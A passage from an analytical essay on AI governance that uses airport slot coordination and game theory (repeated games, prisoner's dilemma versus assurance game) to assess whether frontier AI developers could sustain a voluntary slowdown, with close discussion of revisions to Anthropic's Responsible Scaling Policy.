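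**Measurable capacity.** An airport can study its runways and declare that it can handle 40 flights an hour. People dispute such figures, but aircraft visibly queue when the figure is too high. Nobody can observe how much AI progress a society can absorb, and a limit that is too high may go unnoticed until something goes badly wrong.

Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to define a trigger. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic redefined this threshold in February, changed how it would apply it in April and revised it again in July. The company wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", even though it has access to all of its own data.

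Under the July version, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the overall pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If a measure of capability would grow 9-fold in a year without much help from AI, it would grow 81-fold at the doubled pace. Anthropic would not count a case in which AI made research much faster but other obstacles slowed it down by as much.

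METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier isn't directly comparable with this threshold, though the two sound close. The estimate covered only well-specified tasks, whereas the threshold concerns overall capability and compares it with a period before AI contributed much. If an industry-wide scheme used such a trigger, any developer could plausibly argue that nobody had reached it.

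Mengesha adds that companies may prefer vague triggers because vagueness preserves their bargaining power with regulators and competitors. A badly set trigger can raise false alarms, which undermine trust and lead to pressure for weaker rules, or fail to give a warning, which lets harm accumulate.

**Visibility of breaches.** A developer can train a model for weeks without its competitors knowing, whereas an airline cannot secretly operate an extra flight from O'Hare. Anthropic has promised to match certain precautions if its competitors take them, but concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether they have. Embedded evaluators could provide some of that information.

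**Repetition.** Airlines that refuse to cooperate this summer meet the same facilitator and competitors next summer. In a repeated game, a participant may give up a gain today to keep others cooperating later. Suppose cheating brings a one-time gain *g* and then costs *l* in every later round because the others stop cooperating. If δ is the chance that each round is followed by another, cooperation pays when:

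δ·l / (1 − δ) ≥ g

If cheating brings a participant a one-time gain of 3 and then a loss of 1 in each later round, the participant does at least as well by cooperating when δ is 0.75 or higher. The expected future losses total 9 when δ is 0.9, which outweighs the gain, but only 1 when δ is 0.5, so the participant cheats.

An airline can be almost certain of another season. AI developers also compete repeatedly, releasing new models every few months, but some think recursive self-improvement could give one company a lasting lead. A developer that expects the next two or three models to determine who gets that lead has a low δ, and the prospect of later retaliation will not deter it. The companies most worried about rapid progress may therefore find cooperation hardest to sustain.

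The small number of frontier developers is an advantage because few small companies can afford a frontier run, which leaves fewer potential free riders. Dawson and Segerson cite a 1997 European Environment Agency survey that found a good deal of free riding by small and medium-sized companies in agreements made through trade associations. These companies might not affect the results much, but resentment of them could break up the agreement.

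This advantage would shrink during a long slowdown, because the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling. An agreement among the five current leaders would need a way to include newcomers, as Level 3 has for airlines, or developers outside it would gradually catch up.

**Rivals abroad.** An airline cannot avoid a limit at O'Hare by flying to Shanghai, because its passengers want to go to Chicago. A Chinese developer, however, can offer its models to much of the world without entering the United States. A binding American tier burdens that developer only if it depends on American chips or customers. Otherwise, its m in the rule is close to zero, and it slows down only if the direct benefit exceeds the cost.

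The verified pause that Anthropic suggested in June would need developers in several countries to take part, which the Council on Foreign Relations calls an extremely complex process of arms control. AI Futures Project suggests a more modest form of reciprocity, in which the United States would tighten its risk limits if China introduced similar regulation and relax them if China accelerated. But each government would have to recognise restraint in the other, which is harder than seeing whether an airline has cancelled a flight.

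### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Whether developers could sustain a voluntary slowdown also depends on what they would do if their rivals stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would keep racing. In an assurance game, each prefers to slow down if the others do, and races only because it fears that they won't. The following payoffs for two developers illustrate the difference, with higher numbers better:

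| Outcome for one developer | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 | 4 |
| It races while the other slows down | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It slows down while the other races | 1 | 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer with proof that the other has stopped still does better by racing, which has a payoff of 4, than by slowing down, which has a payoff of 3. Changing that choice takes a penalty, and a penalty of 1.5 for racing would make slowing down better whatever the other developer did. In an assurance game, reliable information that the other has stopped may be enough to make a developer slow down.

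Assurance that rivals will slow down has to be very reliable if there are several developers. In the assurance game above, slowing down is worthwhile for a developer if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the other will do the same. Now suppose it has four rivals, and if it slows down while even one of them races, it ends up as badly off as in the two-developer game. If it gives each an independent 80% chance of slowing down, the chance that all four do is only 41%, so it races. It would need to be about 84% confident in each. Five developers that all want a slowdown can therefore end up racing.

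Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes assurance-game preferences. Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow its own work, or stop for a time, if the other leading developers verifiably did so too. This statement is a forecast and does not bind the company. The essay adds that a credible pause would have to specify what starts it, what ends it and who settles disputes, but it does not supply these terms.

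Such offers are weak evidence of an assurance game, because a developer in a prisoner's dilemma could make them too, confident that its rivals would never all accept. Tens of thousands of people signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, but no developer paused. Felstead explains this by developers' lack of confidence that others would follow, which would fit an assurance game. The response does not settle the question, however, because companies that wanted to race regardless of what others did would not have paused either.

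The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks. On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause. According to Semafor, an executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

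Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The cautious developer would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This is similar to Daniel's argument that small airlines fill the gap when a large one cuts its flights. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, which means it changed its policy because of what it expected competitors to do.

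The new policy contains three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them can require a delay, but only once Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, meaning one that reaches the threshold for automated research, or is about to have one:

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It can stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
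- **Competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it. This need not involve a delay.

None of these requires Anthropic to slow down if a careless competitor is close behind. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but does not commit to doing so. A player in an assurance game behaves this way, cooperating when the others do and racing when they don't. The promise to use a lead for safety would also make little sense for a company that always preferred to race. But Anthropic has not yet had to keep either promise about delays, and it decides for itself whether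 the conditions apply.

The older policy was already partly conditional. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI point out that a footnote had always allowed exceptions. At first it covered only an extreme emergency, but the second version extended it to cases where any rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. Mengesha calls this clause a relaxation of commitments because it let Anthropic do less when others did less but did not help anyone coordinate a response.

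The biggest change in February was to Anthropic's starting point. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not follow. It now begins with weaker ones and adds to them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The starting point matters a great deal in an assurance game because both a common slowdown and a common race can last once they have begun. If every developer adopted Anthropic's new policy and waited for evidence that the others were being careful, all of them could keep their commitments without any of them slowing down.

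Under the old policy, Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had passed a threshold, because passing one could force it to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop. Williams and Freund think an honest account of what a company will do is better than a commitment it won't keep, but they worry that other companies will cite the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. A developer that judges for itself whether it has passed a threshold will always be tempted not to declare it, which is a good reason to give the decision to someone else.

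Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in November does not fit either game neatly, since the company slowed down without waiting for its rivals. But developers can choose how much to slow down, and the first few weeks may improve security more than they reduce competitiveness. The delay shows that *b* can exceed *c* for a short pause. It is weak evidence about a year-long pause, which would give rivals time to overtake the developer that paused.

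A better sign of a developer's preferences is whether it helps others check what it is doing. In an assurance game, a developer that intends to slow down benefits from proving it, because proof makes its rivals more willing to join. One that intends to race while others wait has a reason to stay hard to inspect. Anthropic and OpenAI look somewhat more like players in an assurance game than they did before September, because both promised to admit embedded evaluators, though neither has given them full access. There is less evidence about Google, Meta and SpaceXAI.

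Developers may not all have the same incentives. If four of them would slow down together but the fifth would take advantage of it, better information makes matters worse, because the four learn that the fifth would exploit their restraint and they race too. In that case, a voluntary tier can work only if someone can restrain the fifth.
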